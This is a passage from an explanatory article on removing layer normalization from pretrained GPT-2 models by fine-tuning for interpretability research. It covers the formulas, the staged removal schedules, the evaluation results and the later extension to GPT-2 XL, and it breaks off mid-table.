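# Removing layer normalization from pretrained transformers by fine-tuning

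## What does layer normalization do, and why remove it?

Layer normalization (LN) is a rescaling step in almost every large language model built on the transformer, the neural network design used in GPT and similar models. A transformer represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a vector of numbers, and LN rescales that vector to a standard size before each part of the network processes it. This keeps training stable, but it also makes the trained network harder to analyze piece by piece, because the amount of rescaling depends on the whole vector.

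Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, removed layer normalization from GPT-2 Small after the model had finished training. The method replaces the computed amount of rescaling with a constant, then trains the model a little further (fine-tunes it) so that its weights adapt. The goal was to help mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a network computes from its weights and internal values. GPT-2 Small is the smallest model in a family that OpenAI released in 2019, and most later work on removal has used the same family.

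### The parts of GPT-2

GPT-2 reads a sequence of tokens and predicts the next token at every position. It first looks up a vector for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the position. In GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million parameters, these vectors have 768 coordinates. Their sum begins the *residual stream*, a running vector for each token to which every later component adds its output. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treat the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the starting vector and everything that earlier components have added.

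Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) both add their outputs to each token's vector. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query from the current token's vector and a key from the vector of each token up to and including the current one. The match between query and key determines each token's weight. The head then computes a weighted sum of the tokens' values, which are linear transformations of their vectors. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result (a "neuron"), and multiplies by a second matrix. A layer of attention heads followed by an MLP makes a block, and GPT-2 Small has 12 blocks.

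After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives probabilities. Model quality is usually measured by cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the true next token, measured in nats, with lower values being better. A loss of 3, roughly what GPT-2 Small gets on ordinary web text, means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of e⁻³, or about 5%.

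LN sits at the points where components read from the stream. Writing $x$ for the residual stream, one GPT-2 block computes

$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1(x)), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}_2(x)),$$

and after the last block the logits are $W_U\,\mathrm{LN}_f(x)$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. This arrangement goes by the name "pre-norm": LN acts on the copy that a component reads, and the stream itself carries on unnormalized. Two LN layers in each of 12 blocks, plus the final one before the unembedding, make 25 in GPT-2 Small.

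### The formulas

The operation comes from Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, who wanted an alternative to batch normalization. Batch normalization standardizes the input to each neuron with a mean and standard deviation that it estimates over a batch of training examples, which ties the examples to one another and works awkwardly when sequences differ in length. LN takes both statistics from a single example. For a vector $x$ with $H$ coordinates,

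$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta, \qquad \mu=\frac{x_1+\dots+x_H}{H}, \qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{(x_1-\mu)^2+\dots+(x_H-\mu)^2}{H}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\gamma$ (the gain) and $\beta$ (the bias) are learned vectors, $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The normalization scale $\sigma$ is the spread of one token's vector across its own coordinates. The network computes it afresh for every token at every LN layer, so it is not a property of the dataset.

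Doubling $x$ doubles both $x-\mu$ and $\sigma$, so the output stays the same (apart from the effect of $\epsilon$). Ba and colleagues identified this invariance and found that LN stabilized the internal dynamics of recurrent networks and cut training time. In a transformer, the next component receives an input of standard size however large the residual stream has grown. This keeps activations and gradients from becoming too large or too small during training.

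Many newer models use a slimmer variant. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that the benefit of LN lies in the rescaling and that subtracting the mean contributes little. Their RMSNorm, without the optional bias, is

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\odot\gamma, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}x_h^2}.$$

RMSNorm performed about as well as LN on machine translation and several other tasks, and it cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. LN and RMSNorm are identical for a vector whose mean is zero. Both divide by a number that depends on the input, so anything that makes LN awkward to interpret also applies to RMSNorm.

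### Everything except the division folds away

Most of the LN formula does not hinder interpretability. Subtracting the mean is multiplication by a fixed matrix, $C = I - \tfrac{1}{H}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones. This matrix removes the component along the direction in which all coordinates are equal and leaves the orthogonal components unchanged. Applying the gain is also multiplication by a fixed matrix, with $\gamma$ along its diagonal.

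Every LN layer in GPT-2 feeds straight into a linear layer: the query, key and value matrices of an attention layer, the first matrix of an MLP, or the unembedding. Call that layer's matrix $W$ and its bias $c$. Then

$$W\,\mathrm{LN}(x)+c \;=\; \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,\big[\,W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,C\,\big]\,x \;+\; \big[\,W\beta+c\,\big].$$

Both brackets contain only numbers that are fixed after training, so we can compute them once and store them as the weights and bias of a new linear layer without changing the model's output. Interpretability researchers call this folding. It leaves only the factor $1/\sigma(x)$, which is the only nonlinear part of LN.

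If $\sigma$ were a constant, that factor would fold in as well, and the LN layer would become an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) that no longer needs a separate step. Batch normalization becomes an affine map after training because it then uses stored averages, whereas LN still computes fresh statistics. Elhage and colleagues suggested that it might be worth training transformers with batch normalization for this reason, but *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) points out that batch normalization does worse than LN in transformer language models.

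A small example shows what dividing by $\sigma$ does. Suppose the stream has four coordinates, the gain is 1, and the bias and $\epsilon$ are 0. One component writes $a=(3,1,-1,-3)$ and another writes $b=(2,-2,-2,2)$. Both have mean zero, and they are orthogonal ($6-2+2-6=0$). With only $a$ in the stream, $\sigma=\sqrt{20/4}\approx 2.236$, and a later component receives $a/2.236\approx(1.34,\,0.45,\,-0.45,\,-1.34)$. With both present, the stream holds $a+b=(5,-1,-3,-1)$ and $\sigma=\sqrt{36/4}=3$, so the part of the normalized vector that comes from $a$ shrinks to $a/3\approx(1,\,0.33,\,-0.33,\,-1)$.

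Adding $b$ has shrunk $a$'s contribution by a quarter, although the two vectors are orthogonal. Consider a neuron whose input weights equal $a$. Without LN, its input would be 20 with or without $b$, because $b$ is orthogonal to the weights. With LN, adding $b$ lowers the input from 8.94 to 6.67. By the Pythagorean theorem, the variances of orthogonal mean-zero components add (5 + 4 = 9), so adding such a component to the stream raises $\sigma$ and shrinks the contribution of everything else. A component that partly cancels the stream can lower $\sigma$ and increase the other contributions.

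### What interpretability researchers complained about

Heimersheim sorts the field's grievances into three groups.

Layer normalization complicates direct logit attribution (DLA), a close relative of the logit lens. DLA multiplies what a single head wrote to the residual stream by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens that head promoted. Because the residual stream is a sum, this would give the head's exact direct effect if there were no final normalization. With normalization, the same direction in the stream moves the logits by different amounts in different contexts, and deleting the head also changes the $\sigma$ that divides everything left in the stream. Researchers have made the same complaint about attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping one internal value for another. Chris Olah and colleagues at Anthropic, in remarks that Heimersheim quotes,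 called the problem "reason #78 for why interpretability researchers hate LayerNorm".

LN also complicates the study of circuits, the groups of components that carry out an identifiable part of the model's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues showed that, without LN and MLPs, a transformer with a single attention layer expands into a sum of separate paths from input token to output logit. One path runs directly from embedding to unembedding, and one passes through each head. A researcher can study each path separately and add up the results. The main text of their paper ignores LN, and an appendix discusses the omission. After folding, each remaining division acts as a variable reweighting of all the paths that pass through it. Paths that cross different sets of layers pick up different factors, so their importance is no longer simple to compare.

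The reweighting also links components that would otherwise not interact. Baroni and colleagues write that LN causes each component to affect almost every later one through the scale. A head in the first block of GPT-2 Small writes into a stream that passes through 24 more LN layers, and its output enters the $\sigma$ of each, like $b$ in the example. This makes it harder to describe the model as a sparse graph in which each part interacts with only a few others.

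The remaining complaint was that nobody knew whether trained models use LN to compute something. *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, a 2022 post from the AI safety company Conjecture, showed that LN can compute. It used normalization as the only nonlinearity in small networks and trained them to separate two interleaved spirals, and then to classify points on a sphere whose eight sections alternate between two classes.

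Stretching a set of unit vectors fivefold along the first axis and normalizing them again moves the point (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.97, 0.26) and its mirror image (−0.6, 0.8) to about (−0.97, 0.26). This nearly keeps only the sign of the first coordinate. Shifting the points before normalizing folds the set over on itself, which approximates an absolute value.

The toy networks had no nonlinearity other than layer normalization (LN), so their reliance on it proves little about GPT-2, which also has nonlinearities in its MLPs and attention patterns. Still, the result meant that researchers could not assume LN was irrelevant to a model's computation. Other work suggested that the final LN regulates how confident the model's predictions are.

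### The usual workaround

In practice, most researchers run the model once on a given input, cache the value of $\sigma$ at each LN layer, and treat those values as constants for the rest of the analysis. He, Ge and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this leaves the model's output on that input unchanged but makes LN a linear function that can be applied to each component separately. In the example, caching $\sigma=3$ splits the normalized vector into $a/3$ and $b/3$. However, the cached scale gives the wrong result for the effect of removing $b$. With the cached scale, $b$'s contribution is $b/3\approx(0.67,-0.67,-0.67,0.67)$, but removing $b$ and recomputing $\sigma$ shows a difference of about $(0.33,-0.78,-0.55,1.01)$, because $\sigma$ falls and $a$ is scaled up. Baroni and colleagues measured attention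 heads' effects on the logits in GPT-2 Small and found that the resulting error was about half the size of the true effect.

### Why remove it after training

The most direct solution would be to use a language model trained without LN. A few existed by 2024, all very small. Noa Nabeshima's *TinyModel* has four layers, 44 million parameters and a vocabulary of only about 10,000 tokens, and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. It is useful for testing methods, but its capabilities extend little beyond such stories. Baroni and colleagues expected training from scratch without normalization to work only for small language models, and developers of large ones have kept normalization because it stabilizes training.

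That reason applies to training, though, and a finished network may not need to recompute $\sigma$ for every token. Heimersheim notes earlier observations that, at a given layer, $\sigma$ varies little from one token to the next, except at the first position in the sequence, where it is much larger, and at the end-of-text tokens that mark the boundaries between documents. If nearly all tokens are divided by nearly the same number, then dividing by a single constant for each layer, a *fixed scale*, should approximate LN.

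The caching workaround leaves the model unchanged and uses a different saved $\sigma$ for every token, so its linear description holds only for the input at hand. A fixed scale is part of the model and is the same for every token and every text. It folds into the neighbouring weights, leaving no division for an analyst to approximate. However, the fixed scale only nearly matches the original values, and this mismatch occurs at 25 places in a row, so the model's outputs change. Fine-tuning is meant to repair the damage. It also provides a way to test the third complaint. If a model can return to its original loss without any LN layers, then either LN's computation did not matter much to its predictions or other components can take it over.

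## How was it first removed from GPT-2 Small?

Heimersheim replaced the normalization scales of GPT-2 Small a few at a time during about a thousand steps of fine-tuning, so that the model could recover between changes. With a fixed scale $\bar\sigma$ in place of σ, an LN layer becomes

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}+\beta.$$

The name FakeLN comes from Baroni and colleagues, who later extended the method to larger models. Apart from the bias $\beta$, a FakeLN layer's output equals the old output multiplied by $\sigma(x)/\bar\sigma$. If a token's $\sigma$ is 5% above the constant $\bar\sigma$, the next component's input is 5% too large. The error is small for most tokens, so it seems possible to switch all 25 layers at once and let fine-tuning correct the errors.

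When Heimersheim froze every scale at once, the cross-entropy loss either became NaN ("not a number", a sign that the arithmetic has broken down) or stayed far above 20, and further training did not fix this. A model that gave all 50,257 tokens the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8. The frozen model did much worse than that because it confidently predicted wrong tokens.

The network's structure suggests why small errors become so damaging. A working LN layer cancels any earlier error in scale, but when the scale is fixed, an oversized vector stays oversized. The component that reads it then writes an output of the wrong size back into the residual stream, and no later layer corrects it. If most LN layers still work, they limit the damage from the few that have just been removed.

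### Two constants for each layer

The first step was to measure σ at each LN layer on 16 prompts from OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. Heimersheim then computed two averages, $\bar\sigma$ over every token after the first in each prompt and $\bar\sigma_0$ over only the first tokens.

The second constant is needed because σ is much larger at the first position. Suppose ordinary tokens at some layer have a σ of 2 and the first token has a σ of 14. Dividing everything by 2 would leave the first token's vector seven times too large. Every later token can attend to the first one, so the error would spread through the sequence. Dividing the first token's vector by its own average σ avoids this.

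The procedure also uses $\bar\sigma_0$ for end-of-text tokens, whose σ is also unusually large, but only in one branch of the attention layers. This is only a rough approximation, because the average at the first position may not suit these tokens. Heimersheim suggested improving this by computing separate averages for the first position and end-of-text tokens, and using more data for both.

The averages come from only 16 prompts, and $\bar\sigma_0$ from only 16 tokens, but rough values are good enough because the gain $\gamma$ remains trainable. Only the ratio $\gamma/\bar\sigma$ affects the output, so fine-tuning can correct for a constant that is somewhat too high or too low. The measured average mainly determines how much the switch initially disturbs the model.

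Both special cases must eventually be removed, because the layer can't be folded into the next layer's weights while its divisor depends on whether a token comes first or ends a document. Baroni and colleagues later needed only one constant per layer from the start.

### The order of removal

With the constants in hand, the fine-tuning goes through six stages:

1. Train for about 200 steps with all LN layers working.
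2. Remove the LN before each MLP, from the first block to the last.
3. Remove the LN before attention for the queries and keys only.
4. Remove it for the values.
5. Remove the final LN.
6. Withdraw the special constant for end-of-text tokens, then the one for the first position, so that every token uses $\bar\sigma$.

The first 200 steps let the model adjust to OpenWebText. The released checkpoint does surprisingly badly on this dataset, with a loss of 3.095, and ordinary fine-tuning lowers that to 2.989 within 1,000 steps. If LN removal began immediately, the model would have to adapt to new data and a new architecture at the same time.

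A typical removal then raises the loss from about 3.0 to 3.5, and occasionally to 5. Ten to a hundred steps of training usually bring it back to between 3.0 and 3.1. In some of the runs Heimersheim reports, the loss spiked to around 20 and still recovered.

The first LN layer removed, whichever it is, tends to cause a rather large bump in the loss, while later removals are sometimes barely visible. Heimersheim's tentative explanation was that the model has to learn one particular thing to stop using LN, after which the rest is easy, though what that thing might be remained a guess. This pattern favours starting with the layers that are easiest to remove, which were usually the ones before the MLPs.

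In the original model, one LN layer feeds the query, key and value matrices of each attention block. Heimersheim split this LN in two, fixing the scale for the queries and keys first while the values still received the normalized input. Heimersheim found that the value branch was more sensitive, and removing its LN second made fine-tuning more stable. Only this branch needed the special constant for end-of-text tokens, and early attempts to remove its LN failed until that constant was in place.

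A plausible reason is that queries and keys only determine the attention weights, which always add up to 1. If a key is too large, the head may attend to the wrong token, but its output is still an average of value vectors of normal size. An oversized value vector enters that average directly, and the head adds the result to the residual stream. A few tokens with a large σ can therefore do much more harm through the values than through the queries or keys.

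The final LN is removed last because a trial that removed it first went badly. The loss rose very high and had fallen only to 3.138 after 400 steps. That trial also skipped the initial steps with LN working, so the order may not be the only cause. However, in all the runs that left the final LN until the end, removing it caused only a small rise in loss. Keeping it during the earlier stages also helps because it brings every vector to a standard size before the unembedding, so an oversized residual stream cannot inflate the logits.

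The order of the blocks appears to matter little. In a test on the LN layers before the MLPs, one run removed them from the first block to the last and another did the reverse. The losses differed along the way but ended up about the same. Heimersheim thought it might be more principled to remove all the LN layers in one block before moving to the next, but did not try this or search systematically over orders.

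### The training runs and the five schedules

Each training step used 480 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 491,520 tokens. The peak learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, was $6\times10^{-4}$. Most runs lasted around 1,000 steps, or about 500 million tokens, and took about two hours on a single A100, a data-centre GPU.

Heimersheim tried many schedules for the removals and published the five best, v1 to v5. The table gives the training step at which each change happened. A range means the 12 blocks were changed one after another.

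| Change | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove LN before MLPs | 50 | 50 | 200–640 | 200–420 | 180–290 |
| Remove LN for queries and keys | 50 | 100–320 | 680–1120 | 440–660 | 300–520 |
| Remove LN for values | 50 | 350 | 1160–1270 | 680–1010 | 540–650 |
| Remove final LN | 300 | 400 | 1640 | 1040 | 660 |
| Withdraw end-of-text constants | 200 | 500 | 1740 | 1060 | 680–900 |
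| Withdraw first-position constants | 200 | 700 | 2040 | 1160 | 920–975 |
| Learning rate | constant | constant | constant | varying | varying |
| Steps in the evaluated model | 850 | 1000 | 2450 | 1200 | 1100 |

The varying learning rate rises for the first 100 steps and then falls gradually, reaching a tenth of its peak at step 2,000.

The abrupt schedule, v1, lists every LN layer inside the blocks as removed at step 50. Freezing all the scales at once broke the model, but v1 did not, perhaps because the final LN and the special constants were still there to limit the damage. The v1 model never fully recovered, though. Its loss on held-out OpenWebText stayed above 3.1 and ended at 3.130, worse than the original model's 3.095, even though v1 had trained on this dataset and the original had not.

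At the other extreme, v5 makes each of its 61 changes at a different step. This avoided large spikes in the loss, but the final loss of 3.006 was slightly worse than v4's 3.000. Heimersheim suspected that the removals, 5 to 20 steps apart, still followed one another too quickly. A difference of 0.006 between two single runs is too small to rank the schedules, but it does show that avoiding spikes doesn't guarantee a better model.

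The LN layers did not have to be removed strictly one at a time. In v2, all 12 LN layers before the MLPs were removed together, as was the LN on all 12 value branches, and the final loss was still 3.014. v3 took 2,450 steps, more than twice as many as v2, and its loss was only 0.004 lower. The method seems to tolerate quite large changes as long as they are not all made at once.

An alternative is to fade each layer out by dividing by a mixture of σ and the constant $\bar\sigma$, and slowly increasing the constant's share. Heimersheim explored this only briefly, and *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) later developed a version that fades out all the layers together.

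### How good was the resulting model?

Comparing an LN-free model with the original GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText would be misleading, because only the LN-free model was trained on that dataset. Heimersheim therefore also fine-tuned the original model with its LN layers in place. This vanilla control separates the effect of removing LN from the effect of extra training. For v4 and v5, the appropriate control is the one trained for 1,200 steps with the varying learning rate.

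The evaluation also used the Pile and HellaSwag. The Pile is a large collection of text from many sources, including computer code and legal documents, and tests how well the model does outside its fine-tuning data. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a passage.

| Model | OpenWebText loss | The Pile loss | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
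| Original model | 3.095 | 2.856 | 29.56% |
| Vanilla control, 1000 steps, constant rate | 2.989 | 2.880 | 29.82% |
| Vanilla control, 2000 steps, constant rate | 2.978 | 2.905 | 29.64% |
| Vanilla control, 1200 steps, varying rate | 2.966 | 2.850 | 30.01% |
| LN-free v1 | 3.130 | 3.057 | 29.17% |
| LN-free v2 | 3.014 | 2.926 | 29.54% |
| LN-free v3 | 3.010 | 2.931 | 29.39% |
| LN-free v4 | 3.000 | 2.900 | 29.51% |
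| LN-free v5 | 3.006 | 2.930 | 29.52% |

The best model, v4, had a loss 0.034 nats higher than its control's on OpenWebText and 0.050 nats higher on The Pile. This means its geometric mean probability for the correct next token was about 3% lower on OpenWebText and 5% lower on The Pile. v4 has been the default download since 6 September 2024, according to the *Model Card for gpt2_noLN* from Apollo Research, the AI safety organization where Heimersheim did the work.

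v4's lead over v2 comes partly from its learning rate. The varying rate and 200 additional steps lowered the vanilla control's loss by 0.023, while v4 improved on v2 by only 0.014. The gap between v2 and its own control is 0.025 on OpenWebText and 0.046 on The Pile. Both gaps are smaller than v4's, though only marginally on The Pile. So v4 is the better language model, but the table does not show that its removal schedule did less damage.

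On HellaSwag, v4 scored 29.5% and its control 30.0%. (Heimersheim attributes the 30.0% to the original model, which scored 29.56%.) HellaSwag is a weak test for such a small model. Random guessing gives 25%, and with about 10,000 questions the standard error of a score is close to half a percentage point, about as large as the gap between v4 and its control. The losses are more reliable evidence. Two sample stories from v2 and two from a model with LN also showed no notable difference in quality.

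Heimersheim translated the 0.05 gap in loss into a difference in model size, using published graphs based on a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and the amount of text it trains on. Heimersheim estimated that the gap is equivalent to shrinking GPT-2 Small by about a fifth, from 117 million parameters to 93 million, at the same compute budget. (OpenAI originally gave the size as 117 million, but the correct count is 124 million.)

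The estimate is rough. In one widely used version of the law, the limited size of a model with $N$ parameters adds $406.4/N^{0.34}$ to its loss. This term is 0.73 for 117 million parameters and 0.79 for 93 million, a difference of 0.06 if both models train on the same text. With the same compute, however, the smaller model could train on about a quarter more text and make up part of the difference. A gap of 0.05 would then correspond to a model with fewer than 93 million parameters.

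Heimersheim called the gap significant by the standards of modern language models and did not expect anyone to remove LN from a commercial model. But interpretability researchers study GPT-2 Small because it is a convenient example of a language model, not for its performance, so an LN-free model of nearly the same ability could replace it.

Heimersheim also concluded that LN layers probably play no important role in language modelling, and that the common practice of caching σ probably does not hide important behaviour. The first conclusion needs some care because the original model fails completely with fixed scales, which shows that its weights do depend on LN. The experiment shows that a short period of training can find other weights that do almost as well without it. Heimersheim tested only the smallest GPT-2, and noted that larger models might rely on LN more or be harder to fine-tune.

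### What remained puzzling

Removing LN raised v4's loss more on The Pile than on OpenWebText, which suggested to Heimersheim that an LN-free model might generalize worse to unfamiliar text. But removal also narrowed the gap between the model's losses on the two datasets, from 0.116 in the control to 0.100 in v4, and this left Heimersheim unsure what to conclude. The Pile had the lower loss to begin with, so a larger increase there must narrow the gap. Both observations therefore come from the same difference of 0.016, and the second does not really count against the first.

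The pattern is not consistent across the five runs either. Compared with its nearest control, which trained for 2,000 steps, v3's loss was 0.032 higher on OpenWebText but only 0.026 higher on The Pile. The comparison is imperfect because v3 trained for 450 more steps. Fine-tuning at a constant learning rate also raised the loss on The Pile in models that kept their LN layers, from 2.856 to 2.880 after 1,000 steps and 2.905 after 2,000, so part of what looks like poor generalization may come from specializing in OpenWebText.

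Unfamiliar tokens are another possible cause. Baroni and colleagues later found that some tokens in The Pile, such as tabs and carriage returns, never occur in OpenWebText, and that losses at some of these tokens were unusually high. Fine-tuning on OpenWebText does not train a model to process them with a fixed scale. But when Baroni and colleagues excluded sequences containing such tokens, the penalty for their own LN-free GPT-2 Small did not shrink, so missing tokens are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

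The other puzzle is that the loss began to rise again near the end of the v4 and v5 runs, long after the last LN layer was removed. This happened even though the learning rate was falling and each step changed the weights less. Heimersheim had no explanation. The rise does not affect the published scores, which come from the snapshot with the lowest validation loss in each run. For v4, this was step 1,200, 40 steps after the last special constant was removed.

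## What made removal work up to GPT-2 XL?

Baroni, Heimersheim and colleagues extended the method from GPT-2 Small to the whole GPT-2 family. The largest model, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times as many as Small. They still replaced σ with a constant in one LN layer after another while fine-tuning on OpenWebText, but they chose the constants differently and added a training penalty that keeps the vectors of different tokens at similar scales.

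The larger models have more LN layers to remove. GPT-2 Medium has 24 blocks and 355 million parameters, Large has 36 blocks and 774 million, and XL has 48 blocks. Each block needs three removals, because the method still splits the LN before attention into one for the queries and keys and one for the values. Including the final LN, Small needs 37 removals and XL needs 145, and one bad removal can ruin the run.

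### How the larger models broke

Heimersheim's recipe failed on GPT-2 Large and XL, but accounts differ on whether it worked on Medium. Baroni and colleagues write in a post about the project that the original method worked on Small and Medium without modification. In their paper, they mention that an early version without the training penalty worked on Small but not on larger models.

The usual failure was an explosion of the gradients, the numbers the optimizer uses to update each weight. In some runs the gradients grew over several steps until the model was ruined, and in others the model collapsed in a single step.

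"Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time" suggests that both failures came from a mismatch between the constant that replaced σ and the vectors' actual σ. Heimersheim measured the constants once, before fine-tuning. But each training step changes the weights, which changes the residual stream, so the average σ drifts. By the time a layer's normalization is removed, its constant may be out of date.

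A mismatch distorts the gradients as well as the outputs. Take a weight matrix $W$ that reads a token's normalized vector, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$'s output. With a gain of 1 and no bias, the token's contribution to the gradient of $W$ is

$$\delta\,\mathrm{LN}(x)^{\top}\ \text{ with LN}, \qquad \frac{\sigma(x)}{\bar\sigma}\,\delta\,\mathrm{LN}(x)^{\top}\ \text{ with FakeLN}.$$

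Because $\mathrm{LN}(x)$ has almost the same length for every token, LN prevents a token from dominating the update just because its vector is large. With FakeLN, a token whose $\sigma(x)$ is three times the constant $\bar\sigma$ contributes three times as much to the update as it would with LN, for the same $\delta$. LN also divides the gradient flowing back into the residual stream by $\sigma(x)$, which weakens it for large vectors, whereas FakeLN always divides it by $\bar\sigma$.

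These formulas suggest how a cascade could develop. An update that enlarges the residual stream gives the next step larger inputs and gradients, so the next update may enlarge the stream further. Each removal leaves fewer LN layers to interrupt this process. A collapse in one step would be consistent with a constant that was badly wrong from the start. The mismatch is only the authors' best guess, and *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Khara and colleagues, 2026) still lists the causes of the instability as an open question.

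Most of the explosions happened during the removal of LN from the value branches. The size of the loss spikes was a poor predictor of these explosions. In the published runs, the query, key and value removals caused only small spikes. The largest spikes came during the MLP removals, which were done first, and this fits Heimersheim's experience with first removals.

### Measuring the constant at the moment of removal

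The new procedure measures the average σ throughout fine-tuning. For a batch that contains $N$ tokens in all, the average at a given LN layer is

$$\sigma_{\mathrm{avg}}=\frac{\sigma_1+\sigma_2+\dots+\sigma_N}{N},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the normalization scale of token $i$. The training code recomputes this average for each batch. When the layer's turn comes, $\bar\sigma$ takes the current value of the average and stays there.

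If the average σ at some layer rises from 10 before fine-tuning to 12 by the time of removal, dividing by the old value would make a typical vector 20% too large, while dividing by the new one would keep it at the right size. This matters more in a long run like XL's, where the last value branch loses its LN at step 716 and a constant from before fine-tuning would be more than 700 steps out of date.

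In the original models, the first token's vector can be almost ten times as large as the others, but in a sequence of 1,024 tokens, one such token raises the average by less than 1%. A constant set to the recomputed average therefore suits ordinary tokens but is still far too small for the first one.

Recomputation also caused a new problem in the larger models. GPU memory limits how many sequences a model can process at once, so training code splits each batch into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before updating the weights. At first the authors took the average σ from the current micro-batch, but this was unstable when the micro-batches were small. They presume that a poorly shuffled micro-batch sometimes gave an unrepresentative average, which the layer then kept.

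Larger batches often fixed this, and the authors made room for them by using memory better or moving to larger GPUs. They trained on one GPU and expected that several would also have helped. They then tried to imitate a large batch by keeping a sliding window of recent values, and finally settled on an exponential moving average for Large and XL. In its usual form, the running estimate $m$ changes with each new measurement according to

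$$m_t=(1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}+\alpha\,\sigma_{\mathrm{avg},t}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, for example, a measurement that is 20% too low lowers the estimate by only 2%, but the estimate lags slightly behind σ when σ drifts.

According to the paper, Small and Medium did not need the moving average because their batches were large enough. The published settings don't quite fit this explanation. The micro-batches contained 32 sequences for Small, 22 for Medium, 28 for Large and 18 for XL. Large had bigger micro-batches than Medium because it ran with 180 GB of GPU memory instead of 80 GB. So either Large no longer needed the moving average with micro-batches of that size, or something besides batch size made its measurements less reliable.

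Tuning the learning rate also helped. The peak rate was $6\times10^{-4}$ for Small and Medium, $3\times10^{-4}$ for Large and $1\times10^{-4}$ for XL. Smaller updates should make σ drift more slowly, which would also reduce the mismatch.

### A penalty instead of special constants

Heimersheim's recipe gave the first token its own constant and withdrew it near the end. While extending the code, Baroni and colleagues found a bug that kept this from working correctly at the first position. Fixing the bug made the removals smoother, but withdrawing the separate constant at the end of the run almost always caused a spike from which the loss never recovered. GPT-2 Large and XL also kept breaking down.

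The bug may explain why withdrawing the first token's separate constant didn't break Heimersheim's own runs. If the first token never properly received that constant, the model may already have adapted to the ordinary one, and withdrawing it would have made little difference. With the bug fixed, the model doesn't process an oversized first token until the end, when it has no LN layers left to limit the damage. In the earlier example, the withdrawal would make the first token's input seven times larger in one step.

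The new procedure therefore uses a single constant per layer from the start and trains the model to keep its tokens at similar scales. It does this with an *auxiliary loss*, an extra term that training minimizes along with the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}=\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\sigma_i-\hat\sigma)^2.$$

The sum runs over all $N$ tokens in the batch, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The target $\hat\sigma$ is the average σ over all tokens except those at the first position and end-of-text tokens. The excluded tokens don't affect the target, but the penalty still applies to them.

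Suppose a batch has four tokens, the first with a σ of 20 and the others with 9, 10 and 11. The target $\hat\sigma$ leaves out the first token, so it is the mean of the other three, 10. The squared differences from the target are 100, 1, 0 and 1, which average 25.5, so with $\lambda=0.1$ the penalty is 2.55, nearly all of it from the first token. If the target included the first token, it would be 12.5, and the penalty would push up the σ of the other three tokens as well as pulling down that of the first. In real sequences of 1,024 tokens, so few tokens are excluded that leaving them out changes the target much less.

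The penalty applies only at the final LN, which the paper describes as a natural place to set one target for the whole model because every residual stream passes through it. The stream there is the sum of everything earlier components have added, so the penalty can influence all the blocks.

The penalty cannot directly control vector norms in the middle of the network. A vector could grow there and shrink again before the final LN, as first-token vectors do in the original GPT-2 models. In the LN-free models, first-token norms stay moderate at every depth, even in runs without the penalty. Dividing every token by the same constant seems to push the model toward moderate norms anyway, so the penalty may mainly help it adapt sooner and more smoothly.

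The training curves support this reading. The cross-entropy loss had more spikes before the penalty was added, and the penalty fell quickly at the start of fine-tuning. But all the published runs used both the penalty and the recomputed constants, so their results cannot show how much each contributed.

*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* notes that this penalty does not hold the residual stream at any particular scale, because its target depends on the batch. If every token's σ rose from 10 to 20, the target would rise too and the penalty would stay at zero. That paper's method uses a fixed target instead.

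### The removal schedules

In GPT-2 Small, the learning rate rises for 25 steps, and removal begins shortly before the peak, at step 20, with the LN before the first block's MLP. The LNs before the other blocks' MLPs follow every two steps until step 42. The LNs for the queries and keys are removed from step 44 to step 66, also two steps apart, and those for the values from step 68 to step 101, three steps apart. The final LN is removed at step 104, and the model then trains without any LN until step 300.

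This is much faster than Heimersheim's v4 schedule, which removed the final LN at step 1,040. With gaps of two or three steps, the model has too little time to recover fully before the next change. The run uses 157 million tokens, compared with 590 million for v4, consistent with the paper's estimate that the new schedule is about four times as efficient.

The table gives the schedules and some other settings for all four models.

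| | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN before MLPs (steps) | 20–42 | 20–66 | 30–170 | 50–238 |
| LN for queries and keys (steps) | 44–66 | 68–114 | 174–314 | 242–430 |
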